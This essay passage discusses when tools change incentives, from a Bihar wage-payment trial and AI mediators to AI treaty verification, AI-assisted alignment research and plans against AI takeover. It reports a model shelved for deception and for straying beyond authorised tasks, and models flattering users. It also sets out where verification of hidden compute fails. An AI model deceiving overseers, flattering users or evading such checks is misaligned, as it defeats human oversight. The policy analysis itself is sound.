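The researchers chose 69 of 195 blocks at random for the new system, which ran from September 2012 to March 2013 in an area of 33 million people. Spending fell 24 per cent compared with the other blocks. An independent survey of 9,670 households found no matching fall in work, and surveyors found as many finished projects. The number of ghost households fell about 5 per cent, and programme officials' declared wealth fell about 10 per cent.

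Only some kinds of theft fell. Auditors could now check whether a worker existed, but they still had only the worker's memory to show how many days the job had lasted. So the official records showed fewer workers, but the number of days recorded per worker did not fall.

Workers gained little and waited longer for their wages. In the first months, those in the reformed blocks waited 46 days longer than the 70 days normal elsewhere, partly because village officials had to travel to the block office to enter the names. Local officials lobbied hard against the reform. The only figures available at that point showed lower spending and slower payment, so the officials could argue that the reform was wrecking the programme. Bihar ended it after seven months.

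The central government paid the wage bill, so it gained most from the savings. It promoted a similar system across the country, citing the trial's results, and by 2015 nearly every state had adopted it. Spending on wages fell by 19 per cent and stayed lower for several years, unlike the early gains from the clocks in Udaipur. Banerjee and colleagues had no household survey for the national version, so they infer from the Bihar trial that the savings came from a reduction in theft.

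The software changed who could take a cut and who could say no. But the officials who lost out could still get it cancelled as long as the decision belonged to a state government that gained little from keeping it. A different reform in Andhra Pradesh used biometric cards to pay workers, and their earnings rose. Such a reform creates supporters who would notice if it were removed.

### AI agents that bargain

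Several current proposals would use AI to make agreements easier to reach. The most ambitious is Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In his proposal, everyone has an AI agent that acts on their preferences and makes deals with other agents in seconds. If a child in your street has asthma, your agent sets a high price for letting diesel trucks through. A delivery company's agent either pays you and your neighbours or reroutes the trucks. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents waive the charge.

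Krier also applies this to building. A developer's agent would look for a price that every homeowner nearby accepts. Because one owner could demand a fortune, Krier suggests a bargaining club. Each owner privately enters the least they would take, and the software turns the figures into one offer with a common payout. He thinks owners would enter honest figures, because exaggerating could prevent the deal and would not raise their own payout.

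A tool that asks people what they would accept can give them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a developer needs three owners to agree and would pay each of them up to 50, while the owners would accept 10, 20 and 30. If everyone receives the amount the most reluctant owner asks for, honest answers lead to a payout of 30 each. But if that owner claims to need 45, everyone gets 45 and the deal still goes through. The developer could remove the reason to exaggerate by fixing the payout at 40 in advance and asking each owner for a yes or no. However, if the third owner really needed 45, they would refuse, and this would block a deal that would have left 75 to share after meeting every owner's minimum.

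Krier proposes further remedies for holdouts. Owners could pay a regular tax on the price they claim, so at 2 per cent an owner who claimed $10 million would pay $200,000 a year. A group that blocks a project would also have to compensate the people who lose from its veto. These rules might work, but somebody has to impose them, and many of the homeowners who would pay also elect the council.

He acknowledges some other limits. A society must first decide whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet, because that settles who pays whom, and courts must enforce the deals. He accepts that rulers can break their promises, the commitment problem that Acemoglu described, but hopes that public prices and automated audits would discourage this. He also accepts that nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen.

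An agent may also pursue the aims of "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms or advertisers, alongside its user's, as Stocker and Lehr (2025) warn in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. A good negotiating agent can also hurt the other side. An MIT competition, described to Harvard's Program on Negotiation in 2025, scored AI negotiators separately on the share they captured, the total benefit they created and the other party's satisfaction. An agent that scores well only on the first speeds up distributive conflicts without reducing them.

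*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, by the research organisation Forethought, describes a more modular set of tools. Each reduces one difficulty of reaching agreement but still needs people to contribute something.

| Tool | What it does | What people must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitation | Interviews 3 to 300 people in private, maps their disagreements and redrafts a proposal until most accept it | Somebody with authority to adopt the proposal |
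| Negotiation | Gives each side an AI delegate, with a neutral mediator that hears secrets and doesn't pass them on | A way to hold the parties to the deal |
| Arbitration | Gathers evidence, weighs both sides and releases money held in escrow | Courts that recognise the ruling, or money paid in beforehand |
| Confidential monitoring | Checks whether a party kept its promise without revealing its secrets | A penalty for breaking it |

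Forethought concedes that mathematical results rule out a mediator that always makes honesty in each party's interest and also finds every good deal. It also thinks current systems are not secure enough for high-stakes negotiations, and that criminals, price-fixing companies or coup plotters could use the same tools. It therefore suggests starting with small matters, such as setting an office thermostat, or running an AI arbitrator alongside a human one whose ruling takes effect.

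The British government is also funding work on this idea. Obadia (2026) sets out a research programme for ARIA, its agency for funding speculative technology, on the premise that AI is "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements.

### AI as a mediator

The facilitation tool has the most evidence behind it. In 2024 Google DeepMind researchers published results from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them and showed the group the likely winner. The members criticised that statement, and the system revised it.

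In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. The results held up in an online assembly recruited to match the British population. However, the human mediators were other participants, and a professional might have done better.

The groups also had nothing to lose, since nobody had to pay for the policy their statement endorsed or explain it to voters. The experiment shows that an AI can write a statement that strangers will accept, which helps when people disagree less than they think. It did not test a dispute in which one side must give something up.

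Diplomats face disputes of that kind. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes how ComplexChaos, a company that builds on OpenAI's models, used AI tools with climate diplomats in Bonn. Staff of the World Trade Organization, UNICEF and other bodies in Geneva were exploring similar tools for public health. An OpenAI manager said that the approach "improves negotiation outcomes", but OpenAI has an interest in the claim because it supplies the models. Testing the claim would require a comparison with similar delegations that negotiated without the tools.

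The tools could plausibly help a small delegation that lacks the capacity to read hundreds of pages of draft text overnight. But a delegate whose government has ordered her to refuse a target will refuse it however well she understands the other side. To prevent that, the mediator would have to change what she reports home, and then persuade her ministers.

### Caputo and Broughel on bureaucracy

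Writers in the online magazine Pax Machina debated in 2026 whether better tools change what officials want. Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, argued that AI could make bureaucracy more capable. In his definition, bureaucracy is how a large society takes in information, reasons about it, makes decisions and keeps a memory of them, and he thinks AI could improve all four functions. He also thinks AI could make agencies "scrutable", meaning outsiders could follow their reasoning.

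In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist Broughel (2026) replied that this describes what agencies can produce but not what they are trying to achieve. Both men doubt that Krier's agents could replace shared rules, but Broughel thinks officials' incentives are often the binding constraint. An agency that has already made up its mind can use AI to write a better justification for the same decision. Outsiders will be able to follow the reasoning, but the agency won't have used it to decide.

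His main example is public comments. American agencies must invite comments on a proposed rule and respond to the significant ones, or a court may strike the rule down. When GAO surveyed 52 programme offices, almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive change. But big companies have long dominated the process, and some bury agencies in technical material.

Writing a good public comment on a proposed rule used to take expertise and perhaps a lawyer, so sending one was evidence that the sender had something at stake. Suppose a careful comment costs $2,000 to write. A factory owner who expects the rule to cost $10,000 will write one, and someone to whom the outcome is worth only $50 will not. If AI cuts the price to $5, both will send equally polished comments. The agency can no longer tell them apart, so it may discount them all, and the factory owner has less reason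 to include real evidence. Even before generative AI, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake. A reader of Krier's essay raised the same problem with job applications, which AI now lets people send in bulk.

In this case a tool changes incentives for the worse, but an agency can replace the lost signal. It could verify who sent a comment, or ask for evidence that is still hard to fake, such as the factory's own measurements.

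Caputo's reply to Broughel's essay accepts that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary, but he thinks AI might help to create those incentives because Congress, courts and the public could use it to oversee agencies directly. This is most convincing where a penalty already exists. A court can already strike down a rule that ignored an important comment, so a tool that finds every unanswered comment raises the chance of detection (p) where the penalty (F) is high. It is less convincing where officials shaped the decision in private, because the public file then holds only the justification, which AI will have helped to write.

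In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, political scientist Henry Farrell and statistician Cosma Shalizi criticize the broader idea that AI could replace officials altogether. Their essay responds partly to Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), who argued that very capable AI could make states either despotic or too weak to govern.

Farrell and Shalizi point out that much of an official's work is choosing between goals that can't be measured on the same scale. An American jobs agency of the 1930s, for example, had to choose between reviving the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. Like Wildavsky, writing about budgets, they think no calculation can settle such a choice. Monge (2026), in *Government is a messy job*, also considers settling conflicts between interests, and answering for the result, a central part of government work.

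Officials are likely to manipulate any new measure. When China's leaders judged provincial officials by economic growth, the officials inflated the statistics. If leaders instead rely on AI summaries of internal reports, officials can have their staff write reports that produce flattering summaries. An AI that also checked tax receipts or electricity use would be harder to fool, but officials would still look for ways to do it.

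They also argue that language models are good at finding common themes in public comments and poor at spotting the rare comment that tells an agency something new. That was a fair criticism of software that sorts comments into clusters, but it weakens as models become able to read each comment closely. An agency can test a model by hiding ten unusual but important comments in an old file and counting how many it finds.

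They do think AI could translate between the jargons of the American armed services, whose different terms cause real failures of coordination, and could connect facts scattered across an organisation's offices. But they expect rival factions to use better coordination for their own ends.

### When a tool is enough to change a decision

These cases suggest a rough condition. Suppose a change needs the cooperation of a person who would lose L by giving it. A tool can reduce the work involved, which is worth s to that person. It can raise by Δp the chance that somebody notices a refusal and imposes the penalty F. It can also help to deliver compensation m, which the person expects to receive with probability t. The person cooperates if

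s + Δp × F + t × m > L

Suppose a person loses L = 4 by cooperating. A tool saves them work worth s = 1.5, raises the chance of detection by Δp = 0.3 where the penalty is F = 5, and makes a payment of m = 2 arrive with a probability of 0.6. The total is 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 4.2, so the person cooperates, though no single part would have been enough. Without the penalty, the total is 2.7 and the person does not cooperate. Software can supply s and Δp, but F and m usually come from an institution.

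The condition has to hold for everyone whose cooperation is necessary, and some of them may be able to get around the tool. If evading detection lowers the official's payoff by only 0.2, the middle term is at most 0.2, however good the monitoring is. Officials in Bihar could still evade detection when they invented days of work, but they largely lost the ability to do so when they invented workers.

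The people who lose out because of the tool must also be unable to switch it off. Whether they can depends on who pays for it, who has the authority to cancel it, and whether anyone else would fight to keep it. In Bihar they could switch it off, but nationally they could not, even though the software was much the same.

### Running a trial that can end the project

Guesses about L and F are often wrong, so a trial is the best way to learn whether a tool changes incentives. A city might want to try an AI mediator on disputes between property developers and their neighbours. The vendor will probably offer to report how many people used the mediator, how many summaries it wrote and how satisfied the users were. All three could be high even if every dispute still ended in court.

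The city should instead measure decisions, such as the share of disputes that the parties settle within six months. Before starting, it should also list who would have to act differently: the developer, the neighbour who can appeal, and the planning committee that must approve any settlement. If the committee usually overrules settlements, the city has found a political bottleneck before buying a tool.

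Next, the city needs a comparison group. Suppose it picks 100 of 200 disputes at random, offers the AI mediator in those, and handles the other 100 as usual. If the parties normally settle 30 per cent of disputes and the mediator raises this to 50 per cent, a trial of this size would detect the difference about four times in five. It could easily miss a gain of 5 percentage points. If the city can afford it, a third group with a human mediator would show whether the AI adds anything beyond mediation.

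The comparison group must also be free of side effects. A developer who gives way in one dispute might be tougher in the next to make up for it. Banerjee and colleagues had a similar worry, that district officials would make up their losses by stealing more from the unreformed blocks. They compared those blocks with neighbouring ones outside the trial districts and found no extra spending in the unreformed blocks.

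The city should then decide what result will end the project. Suppose the mediator is worth its price if it settles at least 10 more disputes per hundred. The city could commit in writing, before the first case, to cancel the contract if the measured gain is below 10 points. If the mediator has no effect, the city would wrongly keep it about 6 per cent of the time under this rule. If the true gain is 20 points, the city would wrongly cancel it about 7 per cent of the time. The commitment is more credible if someone other than the official who announced the project makes the decision.

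It should also set a decision date and protect the trial until then. Bihar cancelled its reform before anyone had analysed the household survey. The city's first months might also look bad if its staff were still learning the system, or misleadingly good, as in Udaipur and Punjab. A second count after two years would show how many settlements the parties had kept.

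## Technical and political bottlenecks in AI safety and governance

Several companies are trying to build AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual work, and many researchers fear that people could lose control of it. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee alignment, meaning that an AI system reliably does what its developers intend, and no international agreement limits how fast companies may develop this AI. Engineers have designed ways for governments to check each other's compliance with such an agreement. Companies hope that AI can do much of the alignment research, and AI mediators might help rivals reach such an agreement.

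The longest record of governments arguing over how to check an agreement on a dangerous technology comes from the ban on nuclear tests.

### The nuclear test ban

In the summer of 1958, scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and six other countries met in Geneva to work out how to detect violations of a test ban. They recommended about 170 land stations and ten ships, which would pick up explosions down to about 5 kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Underground tests were hard to identify because their shock waves resemble those of earthquakes. The scientists estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would look just like a 5-kiloton test, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites.

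Detecting tests soon looked harder, because American underground tests that autumn gave off weaker signals than the experts had assumed, and physicists calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavity. Negotiators then spent years arguing about the number of inspections. The Soviet government regarded foreign inspectors as spies. The Americans first asked for about 20 inspections a year and had come down to seven by early 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered up to three, and believed that American officials had told Soviet officials that three would be enough.

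In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations without visiting the others. It did not ban underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

Better seismology could have narrowed the disagreement over whether to allow three inspection visits a year or seven. Suppose 100 events a year look suspicious and one of them is a secret test. Inspectors who choose sites at random have a 7 per cent chance of finding it with seven visits and a 3 per cent chance with three. If better instruments cut the suspicious events to ten, three visits give a 30 per cent chance, more than four times the original chance with the seven visits the Americans wanted. So part of the obstacle was technical, but President Kennedy also needed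 two-thirds of the Senate, and the military chiefs and many weapons scientists wanted to keep testing.

Seismology did improve, and in 1996 countries began to sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with a planned network of 321 monitoring stations. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48. Opponents doubted that monitors would catch the smallest tests and that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without testing. Better monitoring could resolve only the first doubt. In 2002 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences judged that monitors could reliably detect a one-kiloton test anywhere unless the tester took special steps to hide it. In 2006 the network detected North Korea's first test, which was smaller than one kiloton. The United States has still not ratified the treaty.

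The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered roughly the nuclear tests that the parties could verify, so verification does shape what governments will sign. By 1999, much of the technical difficulty of verifying a complete ban had been resolved, but the US Senate still voted against ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

AI differs from nuclear testing in several ways that matter for verification. A nuclear explosion sends seismic waves through the whole planet, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one serving a bank. A superpower would have learned little from one hidden nuclear test, but a hidden AI project might give its owner a decisive lead, so governments may demand more certainty. Nuclear tests also became easier to detect as seismic instruments improved, while AI development is becoming harder to inspect because developers need fewer chips each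 year to reach a given level of ability.

### Checking an agreement on AI

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) as a likely cause of human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, and would have to approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored building.

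The American and Chinese leaders would have to sign an AI treaty, companies would have to admit foreign inspectors, and each government would have to respond when the inspectors found a breach. A perfect verification tool would tell every government at once whether anyone was breaking the rules, and would reveal nothing else. Governments would then not have to fear that a rival was cheating while they restrained themselves. The tool would also address an objection that *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) attributes to China, that it cannot accept outsiders' access to confidential models. That objection appears political but is partly technical.

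Existing tools for verifying AI agreements are some way from perfect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks, three that rely on equipment and three on people. Other researchers add chip tracking and searches for hidden sites.

| Method | Available now? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors in data centres | Yes | Needs many people and cannot watch continuously |
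| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Yes | Depends on somebody talking or making a mistake |
| Satellite images and electricity records | For large sites | Misses small or well-hidden sites |
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Largely, if governments order it | Does not find chips already sold |
| Devices attached to chips that record data traffic or power use | No | Cheats could still get round them |
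| Security features inside chips | In part | Rivals may not trust the maker, and older chips may need replacing |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable today. The most demanding kind of audit, which involves continuous monitoring for active deception, is not yet feasible.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think that after about five years of serious effort, states could probably verify rules on the computing inside data centres that a government has promised to open. In one of their designs, a data centre that both sides have inspected would run checks on secret models and report only whether they passed. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons, because a soldier's drone moves around and its software is a military secret.

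Finding undeclared sites is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that governments could track every new advanced chip, which would greatly help inspectors, because a handful of companies make nearly all of these chips and their key components. Existing chips are more difficult to trace. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 per cent in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

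Satellites reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, because of their large cooling plants. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same sort of coolers as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Images are still useful for checking companies' claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that activity on the ground did not always match commercial announcements.

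A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about a month. This assumes that each chip can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second and that the cluster runs at 40 per cent of that speed. A cluster of 100 would take about ten months.

Researchers could also make AI more capable by inventing better methods, without a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the innovations behind two leading models required less computing power than eight H100s provide. No known method would reliably find every cluster that small. Most of the 28 remedies in the paper rely on people or ordinary software. For example, the US securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also pay whistleblowers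 and offer their families asylum.

Good evidence helps only if a government is willing to use it. According to Scher, any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none ever has. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a response to a proposed US-China deal, points out that the people in charge can also explain the evidence away, much as officials in Udaipur excused the absences that the clocks recorded.

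### Whether the designers blame technology or will

The people who design these checks disagree about what is holding an agreement back. Scher and colleagues think their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but write that the political will does not exist. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), the institute's researchers Scher and Thiergart note that many of the ideal tools are not ready but that physical access can often replace them. A government that wanted an agreement could let inspectors into its data centres without waiting for those tools.

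Baker and colleagues put more weight on technology. They think states could eventually be confident in verification, but that cheaters could probably evade the verification devices until engineers solve a long list of problems. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical limits, and concede that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may stop an agreement before those limits do. They also leave open what should happen after someone detects a violation.

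The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed the political will for an agreement and estimated what it would require technically. In its scenario, summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China agree to put their chips in data centres that each side can audit. The group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. It calculates that a state secretly using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which would leave time for the penalty for cheating to take effect.

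That calculation depends on how quickly algorithms improve. In a discussion of the full version of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* scenario, one critic objected that researchers might find a method so efficient that modest hardware would be enough. The plan includes steps to slow algorithmic progress, and one of its authors was open to harsher limits on sharing ideas if there were political will and a way to reduce the harm to free speech.

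### Using AI to do alignment research

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to build an AI researcher that could do alignment work about as well as a person. It set a four-year goal and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team broke up in May 2024, and Jeremy Kahn reported in *Fortune* that the team had never received that share. Baker and colleagues cite his report as an example of a company failing to meet its safety commitments. A better tool could not have helped here, because the team lacked the computing power it needed to build one.

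AI systems do far more research now than they did then, so the idea is more realistic. The people who must act are the heads of AI companies, who decide how much computing power goes to alignment, whether to use a method that makes a model slower or less useful, and whether to hold a model back. A perfect tool would remove the scientific obstacle by producing a method that works and convincing evidence that it does. They and their competitors would still have to accept the drawbacks of using the method.

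Checking the tool's answers is a large part of the difficulty. When an AI writes a mathematical proof in a suitable formal language, a computer can check every step. Alignment has no such checker, because a model can behave well in every test and badly elsewhere. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. So alignment does badly on Sarewitz and Nelson's condition that people must be able to judge a fix by clear criteria.

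The research assistant might also tell its users what they want to hear. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI’s Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, point out that major AI models still flatter users far more than humans do. A team that asks such a model whether its safety method works may be told that it does, even if it doesn't. They count flattery as a technical problem that developers neglect because users enjoy it, so the assistant's unreliability partly comes from incentives too.

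AI that speeds up alignment research may not help if it speeds up capability research just as much. Suppose a company needs 24 months of alignment research before it can safely release a model, and a rival will release a similar one in 12. AI that makes alignment research four times faster finishes the work in six months, before the rival's release. But if the rival uses the same AI to develop its model four times faster, it releases in three months, and the company is late again. AI closes the gap only if companies use it more for safety than for capability, or agree to delay release.

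A company can at least decide beforehand what would count as failure. Under a 2025 plan on Anthropic's alignment blog, researchers would audit a model repeatedly during training, go back a few steps whenever they found signs of misalignment, and try again. If they kept failing in consistent ways, they would change plans and explain why alignment looks intractable. The explanation could be valuable to other companies and to governments, but somebody would still have to hold back the model.

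According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its alignment standards. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. In this case, the information reached people who could act on it, and they did. But a company with other models to sell can drop a release more easily than a company with only one, and the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. Stopping for years while a rival continued would be much harder.

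### Help with negotiating

An AI mediator would have been useful to negotiators in the autumn of 1962. Khrushchev thought the Americans had already accepted three inspections, and a mediator that both sides trusted could have exposed the misunderstanding before he made his offer. It could also have searched for trades, such as fewer visits in exchange for more automatic stations on Soviet soil.

Governing AI requires action from heads of government, the ministers and legislators who can block them, and the heads of AI companies. A perfect negotiating tool would find every deal that all of them preferred to no deal, draft it overnight and keep their secrets, but it would not stop any of them from later breaking a promise. In the experiments where an AI mediator helped strangers write a joint statement, nobody had to give anything up. Companies also face a legal barrier, because competitors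 who agree to delay their products risk breaching competition law. A regulator or legislature would have to permit the deal.

The US-China talks of 2026 suggest that drafting agreements was not the difficulty. After a summit in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Setting up such a channel is mostly a coordination problem, since neither side gains if an accident looks like an attack. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but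 Voice of America found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks.

A diplomat could write that sentence in a minute. The leaders may have understood it differently from each other, or one may have been unwilling to sign it. A mediator could help in the first case by asking each side privately which decisions it meant. If both sides then named the same decisions and still signed nothing, better mediation would not solve the problem.

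The AI Futures Project hopes that AI will also create the political will to act. In its scenario, AI forecasters become so reliable that voters and politicians believe their predictions of what a policy will do. This could work where people oppose a policy because they misjudge its effects, like the 20 workers in Fernandez and Rodrik's example who did not know that they would gain from reform. It would work less well on a company that correctly expects to lose money from the policy. People would also have no reason to trust the forecasters until the forecasters had a public record of correct predictions on contested questions, and a government in a hurry may act before that record exists.

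### Is the obstacle science, competition or distrust?

These proposals reflect three views of why the problem is unsolved. Scher and colleagues hold that alignment is mainly a scientific problem. Developers train models rather than program them line by line, so nobody can read off a model's goals or correct them by hand. Developers still struggle with easier tasks, such as stopping models from lying to users or obeying people who trick them. On this view, even a regulator with full powers would not know what to require, and a treaty would mainly give researchers more time.

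Lindsey's statement and the GPT-6.1 Astra case support this view. Two leading companies reported that their attempts to shape their models' behaviour fell short. However, both cases show only that current methods are unreliable, not how much more work a reliable method would take, and the companies have never tried doing that work without a race.

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House, a British think tank, attribute the obstacle to competition and weak institutions. They write that the United States sees no reason to bind its own industry through a treaty, that international bodies lack the power to enforce one, and that clearer principles will not change this. They expect real progress only after an AI disaster, just as the Chernobyl accident led to international rules on nuclear safety. Anthropic, an AI company, takes the competitive view in *2028* (2026), which calls it essential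 that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese government. A month later, Reuters reported that Anthropic also wanted AI laboratories to have a coordinated plan to halt development if the risks rose. The two positions are consistent if the company would stop only when its rivals did.

In November 2026, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, they gave experts two years to write the text and left open whether it would be binding. The United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Verification is a real obstacle because the software in a weapon is very hard to check. But a government that wanted a ban and feared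 only cheating would have little reason to insist on a non-binding text.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, then proposed a "Manchester Compact" to cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026) that Britain would pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. Some of the designs above might supply the tools needed for independent checks. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had asked for in September. Britain does not need other countries' consent to require companies to disclose incidents at home. Waiting for others may be sensible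 if strict rules would drive companies away, but verification devices would not remove that competitive concern.

Harack and colleagues make the best case for the third view, that better verification would create political will. In the late 1980s, new verification methods helped the United States and the Soviet Union agree to give up a whole class of missiles. States concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades solving the problem of how to verify compliance. Baker and colleagues add that American and Chinese lawmakers have backed away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind each other. Reliable verification would remove a politician's reason for refusing an agreement if that reason is a sincere belief that the other side would cheat.

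The Senate's 1999 vote and the history of biological weapons are evidence against this. States banned biological weapons in 1972 with no means of verification, partly because the great powers did not think secret violations would threaten them much. The Soviet Union then ran a large secret programme. So verification is neither enough for an agreement nor always necessary for one.

Much depends on what the American and Chinese governments would each do if sure that the other had stopped. If each would rather stop too, the race is a stag hunt, and reliable verification might end it. If each would rather take the lead, the race is a social dilemma, and an agreement also needs a penalty that takes effect before cheating brings an advantage. The AI Futures Project argues that China would accept an enforced tie because it is currently behind. It is harder to explain why the leader would accept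 one. In the project's scenario, a series of alarming incidents convinces the American government that it cannot control the race alone. Neither government has said publicly what it would do if the other verifiably stopped, and an answer would be better evidence than speeches about human control.

### Plans for more and less political will

Nobody knows how much political will there will be, so some researchers plan for several levels of it. For example, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by who is prepared to act and how much time that gives for safety work. The last column of the table below applies the diagnosis above to each plan.

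| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work | Where a better tool would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments together | About 10 years | Verification, negotiation and alignment research |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | Alignment research, and tracking of exported chips |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months | Alignment research that gives quick, checkable results |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little, with limited computing power | Cheap methods that the company will accept |
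| E | Almost nobody | None | Work that raises the level of will |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one person's guesses, but the gap shows how much he thinks the risk depends on political will. He still recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, presumably because fewer people have to agree to them. A verification device would help little under Plan D, but an alignment method that takes few resources could help under all four plans from A to D.

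The AI Futures Project's proposal is also called Plan A and has a similar aim to Greenblatt's, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reports as a "verified slowdown". The group does not expect its deal to last forever. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. The group therefore wants the two countries in the deal to finish the alignment work within a decade or two.

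### Assessing one research proposal

Suppose engineers ask a foundation for $30 million over three years to build a recorder that registers all the data entering and leaving an AI data centre, so that a rival government can check the owner's declarations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method of this kind. It would provide evidence that the declared work was done as claimed and that nothing else ran in the building, but it would not show whether that work was allowed or find a hidden data centre.

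The owner of the data centre has to install the recorder, and each country's security services have to be satisfied that it isn't a listening device. If the records don't match the declaration, a government has to decide that this was a breach and respond. A perfect recorder would fix only one step, and the two governments have not yet agreed to limit anything, so the engineers should not promise that it will bring about an agreement.

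Political will may be the binding constraint today and the recorder may still be worth building now. It takes years to develop, and the will might come suddenly, after a disaster, and fade within months. The foundation can estimate the value of being ready by multiplying four guesses:

| What has to be true | Guess | Evidence that would raise it | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments seriously want a treaty within ten years | 0.2 | They assign officials and money to joint tests of verification | A serious AI accident passes and neither proposes limits |
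| The recorder works | 0.5 | Skilled attackers fail to hide a training run from it | They succeed again after each redesign |
| The rest of the system works | 0.4 | Governments trace most of the missing chips and agree on a penalty | A few hundred chips become enough to train a dangerous model |
| Nobody else would have built it in time | 0.5 | Other funders turn the engineers down | A government laboratory starts a similar project |

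The product is 0.02, so the grant would raise the chance of a working treaty by about 2 percentage points. $30 million is a fair price if the foundation values such a treaty at $1.5 billion or more, which is modest for something that might prevent a catastrophe. If the first guess is 0.02 instead of 0.2, the treaty has to be worth $15 billion. The foundation should also consider other uses for the money. A reward scheme for whistleblowers, for example, needs no new technology and might find hidden sites, which the recorder cannot do.

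The recorder would be a safer investment if it were useful without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes testing such methods on American export controls, which already restrict where advanced chips may go and who may use them. The methods only detect violations, but the American government already has the power to punish them. An exporter might accept a recorder in a foreign data centre as a condition of selling chips there. Foreign buyers' responses would also give early evidence of how a rival government might react.

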